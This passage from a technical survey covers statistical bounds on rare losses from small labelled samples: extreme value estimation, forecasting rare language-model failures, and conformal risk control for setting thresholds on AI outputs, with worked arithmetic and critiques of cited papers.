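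In the glitch example, the mean error is 0.1. If instead one output in a million had an error of 100 million points, the mean error would be 100, and a sample of 60 labels would miss the glitch 99.994% of the time. The 95% quantile of the error is zero in both cases, and Wilks's limit covers it just as reliably (own arithmetic).

Familiar confidence intervals can miss rare errors entirely. With the original glitch, 94% of samples of 60 contain no errors. In those samples, a Student's t interval for the mean error shrinks to the single point zero, as does an interval from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data. A nominal 95% interval from either method would therefore contain the true mean of 0.1 only about 6% of the time (own arithmetic). Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, list both among the methods without guaranteed coverage.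 They give an example with lognormal data where the distribution of the sample mean is still visibly skewed at 80 cases, although they note the common advice that t intervals are adequate above 30.

### What a known worst loss restores

The argument above places a small probability on an arbitrarily large loss, so it no longer works if no loss can exceed a known limit b. A lower limit on losses doesn't help. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) shows that knowing that losses cannot fall below zero is not enough to put an upper bound on their mean.

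With b known, the operator can find the worst distribution that is still compatible with the sample. The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality* limits how far the true distribution can lie from the observed one. In its one-sided form, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of losses at or below x is, for every x at once, no less than the observed share minus

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

At n = 60 and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.158. The worst compatible distribution moves the 15.8% of the sample with the smallest losses to b, and its mean is an upper bound on the true mean. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the inequality in the same way to bound quantiles and *CVaR*, the average loss in the worst stated share of cases.

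With 60 labels, this method's CVaR bound for the worst 5% of cases is b whatever the labels show, because the band allows 15.8% of the probability to lie at b. The band's margin drops below 5% only at 600 cases, and even then the bound is 99.9% of b if all 600 losses are zero. For the worst 1%, the bound first falls below b at about 15,000 cases (own arithmetic).

The band is so loose in the tail because its margin is the same everywhere. With 60 cases, the observed share below the median has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, but the share below the 99% quantile has one of only 1.3 (own arithmetic). A margin wide enough for the middle of the distribution is therefore far too wide near the top. With 60 cases, the band can't put a limit below b on any quantile above 84%, whereas Wilks's rule can limit the 95% quantile with 59. However, the band's limits hold for all quantiles at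 once.

A guarantee that relies on the limit b is only as credible as the operator's reasons for believing in b. Some losses have a limit by definition, such as a grade from 0 to 10, but a guarantee about grades doesn't distinguish a serious mistake from a disaster if both receive a 10. When b is a cautious guess, making it ten times larger also makes the bound on the mean from a clean sample ten times larger, even though the evidence is the same.

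### Sharper bounds on the mean and on CVaR

Phan and colleagues compare the main bounds on the mean that need only a known range. The margin that Hoeffding's inequality adds to the sample mean is proportional to the range divided by √n. Anderson's bound, from 1969, uses the worst-case distribution within a band and is never worse than Hoeffding's at the usual confidence levels. Maurer and Pontil's bound uses the observed variance, so it works well when the sample varies little relative to the range. Phan and colleagues also introduce a family of bounds, one of which is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) presents another bound that is strictly tighter than Anderson's when losses lie between 0 and 1.

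Phan and colleagues compute their bound on the mean loss by simulation. For n independent draws from a continuous distribution, the probabilities that a loss falls below each draw behave like n independent uniform random numbers, whatever the distribution is. A computer can therefore simulate these probabilities, match them in order to the sorted losses of every sample that ranks no higher than the observed one, and record the largest mean that results. The bound is the 95% quantile of these largest means over repeated simulations. When losses can only be 0 or 1, it equals the Clopper–Pearson bound.

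The table compares the upper bounds that different methods give at 95% confidence, as a share of b, when every labelled output has a loss of zero (own arithmetic).

| Quantity and method | n = 60 | n = 600 | n = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: Hoeffding, or Anderson with the DKW band | 15.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Mean: Maurer and Pontil | 14.6% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Mean: zero-failure bound | 4.9% | 0.50% | 0.05% |
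| Worst-5% CVaR: DKW band | 100% | 99.9% | 31.6% |
| Worst-5% CVaR: bound scaled by the CVaR itself | 100% | 58% | 4.0% |
| Worst-5% CVaR: largest observed loss | 97% | 10% | 1.0% |

When a sample is clean, no valid method can give a lower upper bound on the mean than the zero-failure bound. If a method gave 4% after 60 clean cases and the worst loss actually occurred 4.5% of the time, 6.3% of samples would miss that loss and the method's bound would be too low. A 95% bound may fail in at most 5% of samples. The bound of Phan and colleagues equals the zero-failure bound here, at 4.9%.

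When losses vary more, the ranking of the bounds changes. If 60 losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, Anderson's bound is 0.65, Hoeffding's is 0.66, and Maurer and Pontil's is 0.75. A t interval would give 0.56, but without the guarantee the other three have (own arithmetic).

Zhu and Duchi developed the newest tests for the mean, which apply to numbers that cannot be negative. To show that the mean of losses between 0 and 1 is below τ, an operator first reverses the scale by replacing each loss with x = (1 − loss)/(1 − τ). These numbers are never negative, and their mean exceeds 1 exactly when the mean loss is below τ. The test then finds the t between 0 and 1 that maximises the product of 1 + t(x − 1) over all cases, and the p-value is one divided by that maximum. After 60 zero losses, the best t is 1 and the p-value is (1 − τ)^60, so the upper bound on the mean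 loss at the 5% level is again 4.9%. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that this p-value is valid for samples of every size. Zhu and Duchi proved it, as did Ming, Shen and Wang independently.

Zhu and Duchi also generalise the Clopper–Pearson test to losses of any size within the range. They prove that taking the smaller of these two tests' p-values is safe, although doing this with two tests normally invalidates the result. In their experiments, the combined test detected true differences substantially more often than earlier methods with the same guarantee. This makes it a good choice when the operator wants to limit the mean.

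*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives an upper bound on CVaR from the DKW band. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows that this bound is the CVaR of the worst distribution in the band. The 2019 paper claims that the bound doesn't depend on the largest possible loss. That would contradict the impossibility result, since a rare, extreme loss can raise CVaR as easily as it can raise the mean. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the claim. The bound depends on the largest possible loss but not on the smallest. Thomas also notes that the bound's margin grows in proportion to 1/α as α, the share of worst outcomes being averaged, shrinks, whereas the margin of an older bound by Brown grows only in proportion to 1/√α.

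*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) contains a bound whose margin scales with the CVaR instead of the whole range, which helps when the CVaR is small. The unknown CVaR appears on both sides of the inequality, so the operator has to solve for it, as in the table.

A simpler bound, the last in the table, follows from Wilks's result (own derivation). Let M be the largest of the n observed losses. With 95% confidence, at most a share ρ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of all losses exceed M, and none exceeds b. If ρ is smaller than α, the average over the worst share α is then at most

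M + (b − M) × ρ/α.

With 600 cases and α = 5%, this bound is M plus a tenth of the gap between M and b. If the largest loss seen is a tenth of b, the bound is 0.19b, while the DKW bound is still almost b. This bound can never fall below M, so the DKW bound is eventually tighter in large samples with occasional severe losses. For rare failures and a few hundred labels, the simpler bound is much more useful.

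When no limit on the loss is credible, the existing CVaR bounds rest on assumptions about the tail that sixty labels are too few to verify. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) requires a tail no heavier than a normal or an exponential one. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) allows heavier tails but requires a limit on one of the loss's moments, such as its variance.

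## Estimating a tail beyond the largest observation

An operator can use extreme value theory to estimate errors larger than any in the sample. The operator assumes that the tail has a shape that fits the tails of many distributions, then uses the largest observations to estimate the two numbers that describe it. But a small sample gives poor estimates of these numbers, and the operator can't use it to confirm that the assumption holds beyond the largest observation.

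### The generalised Pareto model

Choose a high threshold u and keep only the *exceedances*, the observations above it. Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, restate a theorem that Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved. For a wide class of distributions, as u rises, the chance that an exceedance passes u by more than y approaches

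(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the *generalised Pareto* distribution. The scale σ stretches the tail, and the shape ξ determines how quickly it thins out. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law that shrinks like 1/x^(1/ξ). Its variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, and its mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1.

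A ξ of zero doesn't guarantee a light tail. Lognormal errors have ξ = 0, as normal and exponential errors do, but their tails are heavy enough for Kwa and colleagues' result that strict selection loses all its benefit to apply.

The theorem describes a limit and doesn't say how high u must be. An operator who applies the formula above a particular threshold assumes that the limit is already close there, and that it stays close far beyond the data. If k of n observations exceed u, the estimated p-quantile is then

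u + (σ/ξ) × [(k / (n(1 − p)))^ξ − 1],

or u + σ log(k / (n(1 − p))) when ξ is zero.

### What twenty exceedances can establish

Suppose an operator labels 200 outputs, 20 of them have errors above the threshold u = 1, and σ is 1. The table gives the estimated quantiles for three values of ξ (own arithmetic). Its standard errors allow for uncertainty in ξ, σ and the share of outputs with errors above the threshold.

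| ξ | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile (standard error) | 99.99% quantile | Mean error in the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 5.6 (1.7) | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 8.6 (4.2) | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 19 (16) | 62 | 39 |

The three tails are still fairly close at the 99% quantile, which about two of the 200 outputs should exceed. The 99.9% quantile lies beyond the largest of 200 errors in 82% of samples, and the estimates of it differ by a factor of more than three.

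The 20 exceedances are barely enough to tell these cases apart. In a maximum-likelihood fit, ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k when ξ is above −0.5. For ξ = 0.2 and k = 20 this is 0.27, so a 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 0.73. With σ held at 1, errors never exceed about 4.1 at the lower end of the interval, while their 99.9% quantile is 39 at the upper end. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, the operator would need 576 exceedances, or about 5,760 labels if a tenth again exceed the threshold (own arithmetic).

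An operator who assumes that ξ is zero estimates the 99.9% quantile at 5.6, with a standard error of only 1.1. The added precision comes entirely from the assumption. If ξ were 0.5, this method's estimates would average about 10, when the true quantile is 19 (own arithmetic).

### The Hill estimator

The *Hill estimator* is the most widely used way of measuring the thickness of a power-law tail. It estimates ξ as the average of log(X/u) over the k observations above u. Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues (2019), in *Tail Index Estimation*, give a large-sample variance for it that works out to a standard error of ξ/√k. The matching estimate of the p-quantile is

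u × (k / (n(1 − p)))^ξ,

and, according to the 2024 revision by Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries (2024), also titled *Tail Index Estimation*, its relative standard error is about ξ log(k / (n(1 − p)))/√k. With 20 exceedances and ξ = 0.5, the standard error of ξ falls to 0.11. The 99.9% quantile is then 10 with a standard error of about 5. It is lower than the 19 in the table because a pure power law above u = 1 implies a σ of 0.5 (own arithmetic).

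The Hill estimator achieves this precision by assuming that ξ is positive, and it gives a positive estimate even when that assumption is wrong. If the exceedances above 1 are exponential with σ = 1, the Hill estimate averages about 0.60. That value puts the 99.9% quantile at about 16, when the true figure is 5.6. The estimate also depends on where the scale's zero is, which is arbitrary for proxy scores. Adding 10 to every observation in the exponential example lowers the average Hill estimate from 0.60 to 0.08, although the shape of the tail is unchanged (own arithmetic).

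### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold leaves more exceedances, which reduces the random error in the estimate of ξ, but it also includes ordinary observations that don't follow the limiting shape. Danielsson and colleagues quantify this trade-off for tails that follow a power law with a correction that fades at higher values. As the threshold rises, the bias of the Hill estimate shrinks at a rate set by how fast the correction fades, while its variance grows in inverse proportion to the number of exceedances.

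The best compromise uses few of the observations. In theory, it uses the top 78 of 10,000 draws from a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose exponent 1/ξ is 4, and about the top 11 of 200 draws (own arithmetic). In practice, the operator doesn't know the distribution and has to choose the threshold from the data.

Danielsson and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of that size to compare ways of doing so. Their own method picks the threshold that minimises the largest gap between the fitted power law's quantiles and the observed ones, and it gave an average exponent of 3.53. An automated search for a stable stretch in the estimates gave 3.48. Always using the top 5% of observations gave 2.87, and a method by Drees and Kaufmann, which is provably right in the limit of infinite data, gave 2.64. On average, all four methods made the tail look thicker than it was.

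The double bootstrap, another method with a proof of that kind, gave an average exponent of 2.52 in the 2019 paper and 6.18 in the 2024 revision. Danielsson and colleagues attribute the 6.18 to samples in which the method chose the smallest number of observations allowed. An operator who relied on the double bootstrap could therefore badly underestimate the tail.

Estimates of extreme quantiles were worse. All the methods made large errors beyond the 99.5% quantile, even though a sample of 10,000 has about 50 observations there. The methods that did best in the extreme tail did worse closer to the centre, so the best threshold also depends on which quantile the operator needs.

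The 2024 revision adds a test in which only the top 1% of the distribution follows a power law and the rest is exponential. The paper's method chose a threshold inside the power-law part in 92% of samples when the exponent was 2, but in only 59% when it was 4. Each sample contained about 100 observations from the power-law part, whereas a sample of 200 would contain about two.

### Bounding the tail without fitting one shape

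Bai and colleagues' *distributionally robust* method considers every tail that meets some mild conditions, rather than choosing one, and reports the worst value among them. The operator chooses a cut-off and assumes that the density never rises beyond it or, more strongly, that the density is convex there, meaning it falls ever less steeply. The operator then uses the data to compute confidence limits for the density and slope at the cut-off and for some averages over the tail. If all these conditions hold together with 95% confidence, the worst value is a 95% upper bound.

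Assuming only that the density is convex leaves much of the tail unrestricted. A convex density must stay on or above the straight line that continues its slope at the cut-off, so at least the probability under that line must lie close to the cut-off. The rest can lie arbitrarily far away. For an exponential tail, the line accounts for only half the probability beyond the cut-off. If 10% of errors exceed the cut-off, the method therefore gives no finite bound on any quantile above 95%, even if the operator knows the density and slope there exactly. For a tail with ξ = 0.5, the finite bounds stop at about the 93.3% quantile (own arithmetic).

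To go further, the operator needs conditions on averages, such as the mean error in the tail. Bai and colleagues warn that such conditions assume the averages are finite, which is not always appropriate. The impossibility result for means applies to these averages too. The method uses the central limit theorem to set their confidence limits, so its 95% guarantee is approximate in small samples.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on samples of 500 from a gamma, a lognormal and a Pareto distribution, the last with ξ = 2/3. The targets were the probability of landing between the 99% and 99.5% quantiles, which is 0.5%, and the 99% quantile. The table shows their results with a convex tail, for cut-offs at the 60th and 90th percentiles of the sample.

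| Distribution | Bound on the probability ÷ truth | Bound on the quantile ÷ truth | Samples in which the quantile bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3.1 at the 60th, 2.8 at the 90th | 1.43, 1.33 | 100%, 98% |
| Lognormal | 4.1, 3.6 | 1.70, 1.65 | 99.5%, 97% |
| Pareto | 7.1, 5.6 | 3.6, 3.3 | 99%, 98.5% |

A higher cut-off made the bounds tighter, and they still held more than the nominal 95% of the time. Combining several cut-offs gave intermediate results for the probability, and Bai and colleagues recommend it to users who can't tell which cut-off is right. Assuming convexity mattered more than the choice of cut-off. With the cut-off at the 70th percentile and no assumption about shape, the average bound on the probability was 14 to 21 times the true value.

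For comparison, they fitted the generalised Pareto model and computed 95% upper bounds from it. Just above the 90% quantile, these bounds held in only 65% of the gamma samples and 83% of the Pareto ones. But between the 99% and 99.5% quantiles, they held in at least 97% of samples for all three distributions and averaged only 1.6 to 1.7 times the true value. The fitted model did better in the part of the tail that matters most for hard selection. However, these are textbook distributions that satisfy the limit theorem, and a sample of 500 still has two or three observations beyond the 99.5% quantile. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the error that one output in 10,000 exceeds.

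### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers face the same problem when they test a language model on a thousand queries and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a graded measure of risk, which is informative even if no test query produces a failure. For each query, they measure p, the probability that the model's response shows an unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They assume that, at high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. This is equivalent to assuming that the scores have a generalised Pareto tail with ξ = 0. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

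Under this assumption, log p for the riskiest query shrinks in magnitude by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10^−6, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by another quarter for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 10^−4.5 for 10,000 queries and 10^−3.4 for 100,000 (own arithmetic).

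The main tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a lognormal model fitted to all the test queries. They report that 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average (our calculation). The share within one order of magnitude was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

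Jones and colleagues found that their method underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal model. They also forecast the chance that at least one response in up to 500,000 would contain a specified harmful text. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and in the main tests the same prompt generated both. Users who adapt their queries to the model would break that assumption.

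A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), reports accurate predictions of worst-case harm on unseen queries. However, it used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries to predict the other 70%, so it extrapolated to a set little more than twice the size of its sample.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast for 2,050 and got a probability about 60 times too low. They split the prompts at random, so a change in the kind of user can't explain the error.

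Their analysis divides the forecast error into parts. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, given the usual way of assigning probabilities to ranked observations. This is consistent with the slight overestimates that Jones and colleagues saw. The forecast tends to be too low if the tail is thicker than exponential on the chosen scale, or if deployment includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks.

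Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to forecast. For the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error on held-out prompts by a median factor of 3.3. In an artificial game where the model had to keep a password secret, the factor was about 60. Only an operator who can retrain the model can use this method, and it doesn't make forecasts for the original model more reliable.

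*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem reveal only n moments of the distribution of success rates, however many problems the evaluator tests. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts when it answers each of them once. If every prompt has a 1% failure rate, 63% of prompts would produce a failure within 100 attempts. If instead 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the figure would stay at 1% (own arithmetic). Testing more prompts once each can't distinguish these two cases.

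### When the sample lacks a kind of failure

All these methods fail on the glitch example if no glitch appears in the sample. Suppose that ordinary errors have the exponential tail from the example above, with a tenth of them above 1, and that one output in 1,000 has a glitch that adds 100 to its error. Then 82% of samples of 200 outputs contain no glitch. The exceedances in those samples are exponential, and a fit with ξ near zero puts the 99.95% quantile at about 6.3, when the true quantile is about 100 (own arithmetic).

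The whole distribution may still satisfy the limit theorem, but only above thresholds higher than any value in the sample. A goodness-of-fit test on the 20 exceedances would not detect the problem. The robust method's conditions also fail, because the density rises again near 100.

The extrapolation would still be unreliable if the sample included one glitch. With one glitched output among the 20 exceedances, a maximum-likelihood fit would typically give a ξ of around 0.9 (own arithmetic). That describes a continuous power law, with errors of 30 and 300 as well as 100, but almost all the actual errors are either below 10 or close to 100. An operator would do better to find out what caused the large error than to fit a curve through it.

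Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores. An evaluator then has to look for the rare failures directly. When a program can recognise the failure, *importance sampling* greatly reduces the number of samples needed. The evaluator draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the change with likelihood ratios. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples this way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities down to about one in a billion by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common steps.

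These techniques measure a failure the evaluator has already defined. An operator who has never seen a glitch and has no program to detect one doesn't know which failures to make more common.

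## Setting a threshold on calibration data with a stated guarantee

Sixty labels can be enough to set a threshold, even though they are too few to estimate a tail. If losses have a known limit, an operator can use *calibration data*, meaning n labelled cases kept out of training, to choose a threshold that provably keeps the average loss within a *risk tolerance*, α. A case is one use of the system, such as a question and the answer drafted for it. The methods below assume nothing about the shape of the loss distribution, but most assume that later cases resemble the calibration cases and that the loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter.

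### Conformal risk control

A system might send an answer if the answer's score is above a threshold, and otherwise refer the question to a person. The operator gives each case a loss between 0 and B, for example 1 if the system would send a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only turn a sent answer into a withheld one, so the loss in each case falls or stays the same.

*Conformal risk control*, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, has the operator add up the losses on the n calibration cases at each threshold. The operator then picks the least strict threshold at which

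(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, for any n and any distribution. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) show this in a slightly more general form in *Conformal Risk Training*. The calibration cases and the next case must be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The strictest threshold must also meet the tolerance, which it does here because it withholds every answer.

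In the proof, the extra B stands in for the next case's loss, which the operator doesn't know. Suppose the operator did know it, and chose the least strict threshold at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. That choice doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and its expected loss is their average, which is at most α. Assuming the worst value, B, instead can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold can't raise the loss.

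The extra B also sets a minimum sample size. Even if every calibration case has zero loss, B/(n + 1) must be at most α, so n must be at least B/α − 1. For a loss of 0 or 1, a tolerance of 5% requires at least 19 cases, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. With fewer cases, the operator has to use the strictest threshold. Doubling B as a precaution roughly doubles the minimum. Without a credible B, there is no guarantee.

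The operator gives up little by using this rule. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites a theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues that the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below α. For 400 cases, that is about half a percent of B.

How the operator defines the loss matters more. Suppose the system in the glitch example draws one output per case and sends it if it passes the threshold. Only sending a glitched output counts as a loss. At a threshold of 10, every output the system sends is glitched, but the average loss is only 0.1% because withheld outputs count as harmless. The setting therefore meets a tolerance of 5% or even 0.2%. The operator may care more about the share of bad outputs among those sent, but that share can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, and the proof then fails. The next section covers such losses and Conformal Policy Control, which handles them.

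### Guarantees on average and with high confidence

The guarantee of conformal risk control holds on average over calibration samples as well as future cases. With 60 cases and a tolerance of 5%, the operator can accept a threshold with two failures, because (2 + 1)/61 is 4.9%. Over many calibrations with fresh data, the true failure rate at the chosen threshold would average 4.9%, but the rate would be above 5% in 42% of calibrations and above 10% in about 5% of them (own arithmetic, for scores without ties). An operator who calibrates only once doesn't know which of these rates the chosen threshold has.

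An earlier method by Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, *risk-controlling prediction sets*, guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the average loss at the chosen threshold is at most α. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss at each threshold, then picks the least strict threshold where the bound is at most α both there and at every stricter threshold. With 60 cases at 95% confidence, the bound is 4.9% if none fail and 7.7% if one fails, so the operator can accept no failures when α is 5%.

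The table gives the largest number of failures that an operator with a 5% tolerance can accept (own arithmetic).

| Calibration cases | Guarantee on average | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | even 0 is too many |
| 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 9 | 4 |
| 600 | 29 | 20 |

The average guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates many similar systems, since thresholds that are too lax are offset by others that are too strict. The high-confidence version is better for an operator with only one system whose failures would be serious. It needs at least 59 cases instead of 19, and with 60 cases its average failure rate is 1.6% instead of 4.9%.

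### When the operator tries many settings

An operator who tests many settings and keeps one that passes faces the winner's curse. Suppose twenty settings each have a true failure rate of 5%, and the operator tests each on a separate set of 60 cases. Any given setting has a 4.6% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the twenty will show none is 61% (own arithmetic).

Risk-controlling prediction sets need no correction for the number of thresholds examined, because the loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. To choose a threshold whose true average loss exceeds α, the operator must also have accepted every stricter threshold, including those right where the true average loss crosses α. That requires the confidence bound at the crossing to be wrong, which happens with probability at most δ.

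*Learn then Test*, another method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, also covers settings without this ordering. For each setting, the operator tests the hypothesis that its average loss exceeds α, and accepts the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. The tests must be strict enough that the chance of accepting even one bad setting is at most δ. The simplest way to ensure this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. With twenty settings and a δ of 5%, each must pass at 99.75% confidence. Sixty clean cases then give an upper bound of 9.5% on the average loss, and getting the bound below 5% takes 117. With a hundred settings it would take 149, so the number of clean cases needed grows slowly as settings are added (own arithmetic).

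The operator can avoid dividing δ by fixing the order of the tests before looking at the calibration data, starting with the setting that seems safest. The operator then tests each setting at the full δ and stops at the first failure. To accept any bad setting, the operator must accept the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Again, 59 clean cases are enough. However, one unlucky failure early in the order ends the search, even if every later setting would have passed.

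Both versions assume that the operator chooses the list of settings before seeing the calibration results. If the operator adds a setting based on those results, the confidence level no longer holds.

### Handing a case to a more cautious model

A threshold can also decide which of two models acts. In Conformal Arbitrage, a primary model scores the possible answers to a question, and every answer within a margin λ of the top score goes on a shortlist. If the shortlist has one entry, the system uses it. Otherwise a second model, or a person, picks from the shortlist. Overman and Bayati call the second model the guardian, and it is more accurate or more cautious than the primary model. The loss is the guardian's rating of the best answer overall minus its rating of the best answer on the shortlist. Widening the margin can only add answers to the shortlist, so the loss never rises as λ grows,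 which allows λ to be set by conformal risk control.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The primary model was GPT-4.1 nano, and the guardian was the larger GPT-4.1. They calibrated on 400 questions, tested on the other 284, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The tolerance α here limits how far accuracy may fall below the guardian's.

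| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| α = 25% | 62.1% | $0.19 | 28% |
| α = 10% | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62% |
| α = 5% | 80.6% | $0.52 | 79% |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

At the same total cost, handing over questions at random lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at a tolerance of 10% but raised it by 1.1 points at 25%. Calibrating on 300 or 500 questions instead changed accuracy by at most a point or two. With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini as the primary model and a tolerance of 2.5%, the system matched the guardian's accuracy at 61% of its cost. The paper's text gives 40%, which doesn't match its table.

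A second test used 3,552 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, chosen because human annotators had judged one of two answers more helpful and the other safer. The primary model scored helpfulness alone, and the guardian was a rule that picked the answer with the less severe safety violation. Severity was rated from 0 to 3. With 500 calibration prompts and a tolerance of 0.30, the average excess severity fell from 0.68 to 0.25. The system picked the more helpful answer for 33% of prompts, down from 52%.

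Average severity stayed within all six tolerances tested, but the paper's stated guarantee doesn't cover severity. Its calibration loss is 1 when the shortlist leaves out the safer answer and 0 otherwise, so the guarantee only limits how often that happens. Average severity can still exceed that limit, because a single bad choice can have a severity as high as 3. To guarantee a limit on average severity, the operator has to calibrate on severity and set B to 3.

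Overman and Bayati also claim that calibration loses little utility. Their theorem says that the expected shortfall from the best permissible threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n calibration cases. But the proof applies a bound on the expected loss, averaged over calibration samples, to each sample separately, and the chosen threshold varies from sample to sample by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If utility is flat up to the best threshold and drops beyond it, which the theorem's assumptions allow, the expected shortfall also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n (own derivation). With 60 cases, the shortfall could therefore be much larger than the theorem implies.

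### Limiting the worst cases

A low average loss can hide a few very bad cases, so an operator may want to limit the CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst share s of cases. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), by Snell, Zollo and colleagues, extended the high-confidence approach to CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. At each threshold, the operator computes upper limits that hold for all quantiles of the loss at once, then averages them over the worst share. The limits can come from the DKW band or from the Berk–Jones method, which is tighter for the largest losses. With 60 cases, however, both give B as the limit on the average loss in the worst 5% (own arithmetic).

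Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace these limits with an estimate of the chosen CVaR alone. For each prompt, a language model writes a set of candidate responses, and an automated scorer rates how toxic each one is. The system keeps the responses that score below a threshold, and declines to answer if none does. The prompt's loss is the highest human toxicity rating among the kept responses, or zero if there are none. The operator estimates the CVaR of this loss at each threshold and adds 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence. The operator then chooses the least strict threshold for which this sum is at most α both there and at every stricter threshold.

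Because the loss is the worst rating among the kept responses, the guarantee holds whichever one the system picks, including the one that scores highest on a different proxy. However, people would have to rate every candidate. The experiment used 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 candidates each, which would require up to 192,000 ratings. Chen and colleagues instead used Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, in place of human raters. The automated scorer was a version of Detoxify that they had retrained on a biased sample to make it less accurate.

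They drew the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generated the responses with Llama 2 7B, and tested on another 4,000 prompts. They set tolerances from 0.15 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. All three methods kept the CVaR within the tolerance. The new method came closest to the tolerance, so it needed the fewest draws to find an acceptable response. Its advantage over the DKW and Berk–Jones versions grew as the share of worst prompts got smaller. More accurate automated scores also reduced the number of draws.

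The paper's introduction states a finite-sample guarantee, but the main theorem holds only as the number of prompts goes to infinity. The difference is serious when there are few labels. The worst 10% contains 600 losses in an experiment with 6,000 prompts, but only six with 60 prompts. If every calibration loss is zero, the estimated CVaR and its standard error are both zero, so the operator would accept the threshold at any positive tolerance (own derivation). The Student's t interval fails in the same way on such a sample.

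The deployment method that Chen and colleagues suggest creates another gap between calibration and deployment. To save computation, the system draws responses one at a time until one passes. During calibration, a prompt counted as harmless if none of its candidates passed, but unlimited redrawing would eventually produce a passing response to many such prompts. An operator who wants the guarantee to apply should decline to answer if no response passes within the number of draws used in calibration.

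Yeh and colleagues do have a finite-sample guarantee for CVaR. They start from the fact that the CVaR of a loss L is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / s.

For any fixed t, this expression is at least as large as the CVaR. The operator chooses t using separate data, replaces each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/s, and transforms B in the same way. The new losses still never increase as the threshold becomes stricter, so the operator can apply conformal risk control to them. If their expected value is at most α, the CVaR is also at most α.

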